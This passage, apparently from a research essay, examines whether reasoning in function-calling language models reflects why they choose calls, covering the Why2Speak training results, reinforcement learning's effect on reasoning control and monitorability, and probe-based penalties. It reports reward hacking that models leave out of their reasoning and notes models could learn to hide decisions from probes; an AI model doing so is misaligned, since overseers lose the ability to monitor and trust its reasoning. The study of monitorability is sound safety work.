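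Faithful reasoning is probably easiest to find when a function call's arguments take several steps to work out. In the revenue-chart example from Hu and colleagues, the model could have computed the total of 815 internally, but it seems more likely to have used the figure it had just written in its reasoning.

Editing the reasoning would test whether the call depends on it. An experimenter could change 815 to 825 in the reasoning, or "EUR" to "GBP", and see whether the call changes to match. If the model still writes "EUR" in the call, it must be getting the currency code from the request or from what it already knows. None of these studies edited function-call arguments in the reasoning this way.

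### The same model before and after training

No published study seems to apply these tests to one model before and after training with a reward for correct function calls. The models that Esakkiraja and colleagues tested had already been trained extensively, so the results can't show whether such a reward made early decisions more common.

*Why2Speak* comes closest to testing whether the reasoning states why a call was chosen. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward that depended only on whether its decision to speak or stay silent was correct. In a second version, the model earned a bonus if cutting its reasoning short would have changed the decision. They trained each version three times and measured the gap between truncated reasoning and filler, in percentage points.

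| Reward | Gap in each run |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12.6 |
| Correct decision | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Correct decision plus bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

All six trained models have a smaller gap than the original, so they might have depended less on the content of their reasoning. This is weak evidence, because runs with the same reward differ by up to 18 points and the original was measured only once. Probes showed no clear change in when the decision became readable.

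The training did not improve the decisions either. The model's F1 score, averaged over speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 before training and 0.520 after training with the plain reward. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the rollouts earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from. A call reward that greatly improves function calling could affect faithfulness much more.

After training, the reasoning more often gave the right kind of reason for speaking. Agreement with the reference labels rose from 38 percent to 42 percent with the plain reward and to 47 percent with the bonus. The increase may mean very little, because two people who labelled a sample of the reasoning chose the same category only 38 percent of the time. Even with better labels, a model could learn to state the correct reason more often without acting on it.

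### How far reinforcement learning is responsible

A model can decide before it reasons only if it can work out the decision without writing anything down. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link that ability mainly to earlier stages of development. Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without writing, and some architecture changes helped too.

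Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over its written reasoning, meaning its ability to follow instructions about what that reasoning should contain. A model with more control could more easily leave out its actual reasons, though it might not do so. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning.

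If these findings carry over to function calling, rewarding correct calls probably isn't the main source of a model's ability to choose a call without writing out its reasons, but it could lead the model to use that ability more. When short rollouts succeed as often as long ones, the reward doesn't favor keeping reasoning the model doesn't need.

The evidence on control is also mixed. OpenAI earlier reported that a model's control over its own reasoning falls quickly with more post-training. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this control more than tenfold in that study. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise found that the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model became easier to monitor early in this kind of training. But it measured the early gain as the best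 score within the first 300 steps, which random variation alone would raise.

Whether the reward depends on the reasoning may matter more than whether training uses reinforcement learning. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small experiment on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring. When training put direct pressure on the reasoning, the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model used hacking-related words about as often as before.

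By this evidence, it is an advantage that ToolRL's and Tool-N1's rewards don't depend on what the reasoning says, because the model gains nothing by hiding why it chose a call, though it has no incentive to explain the choice either. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. This reward made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models where earlier training had made it harder. For function calls, though, a model might earn such a reward by writing out the call in its reasoning without explaining why it chose that call.

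Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalising a model during training when a probe can confidently predict its decision before it reasons. The penalty might encourage the model to decide later, but it might also teach the model to represent the same early decision in a form the probe can't detect. Mendi and Bent kept probes out of their rewards for a related reason, to avoid training the model on the test they would later use to judge it.
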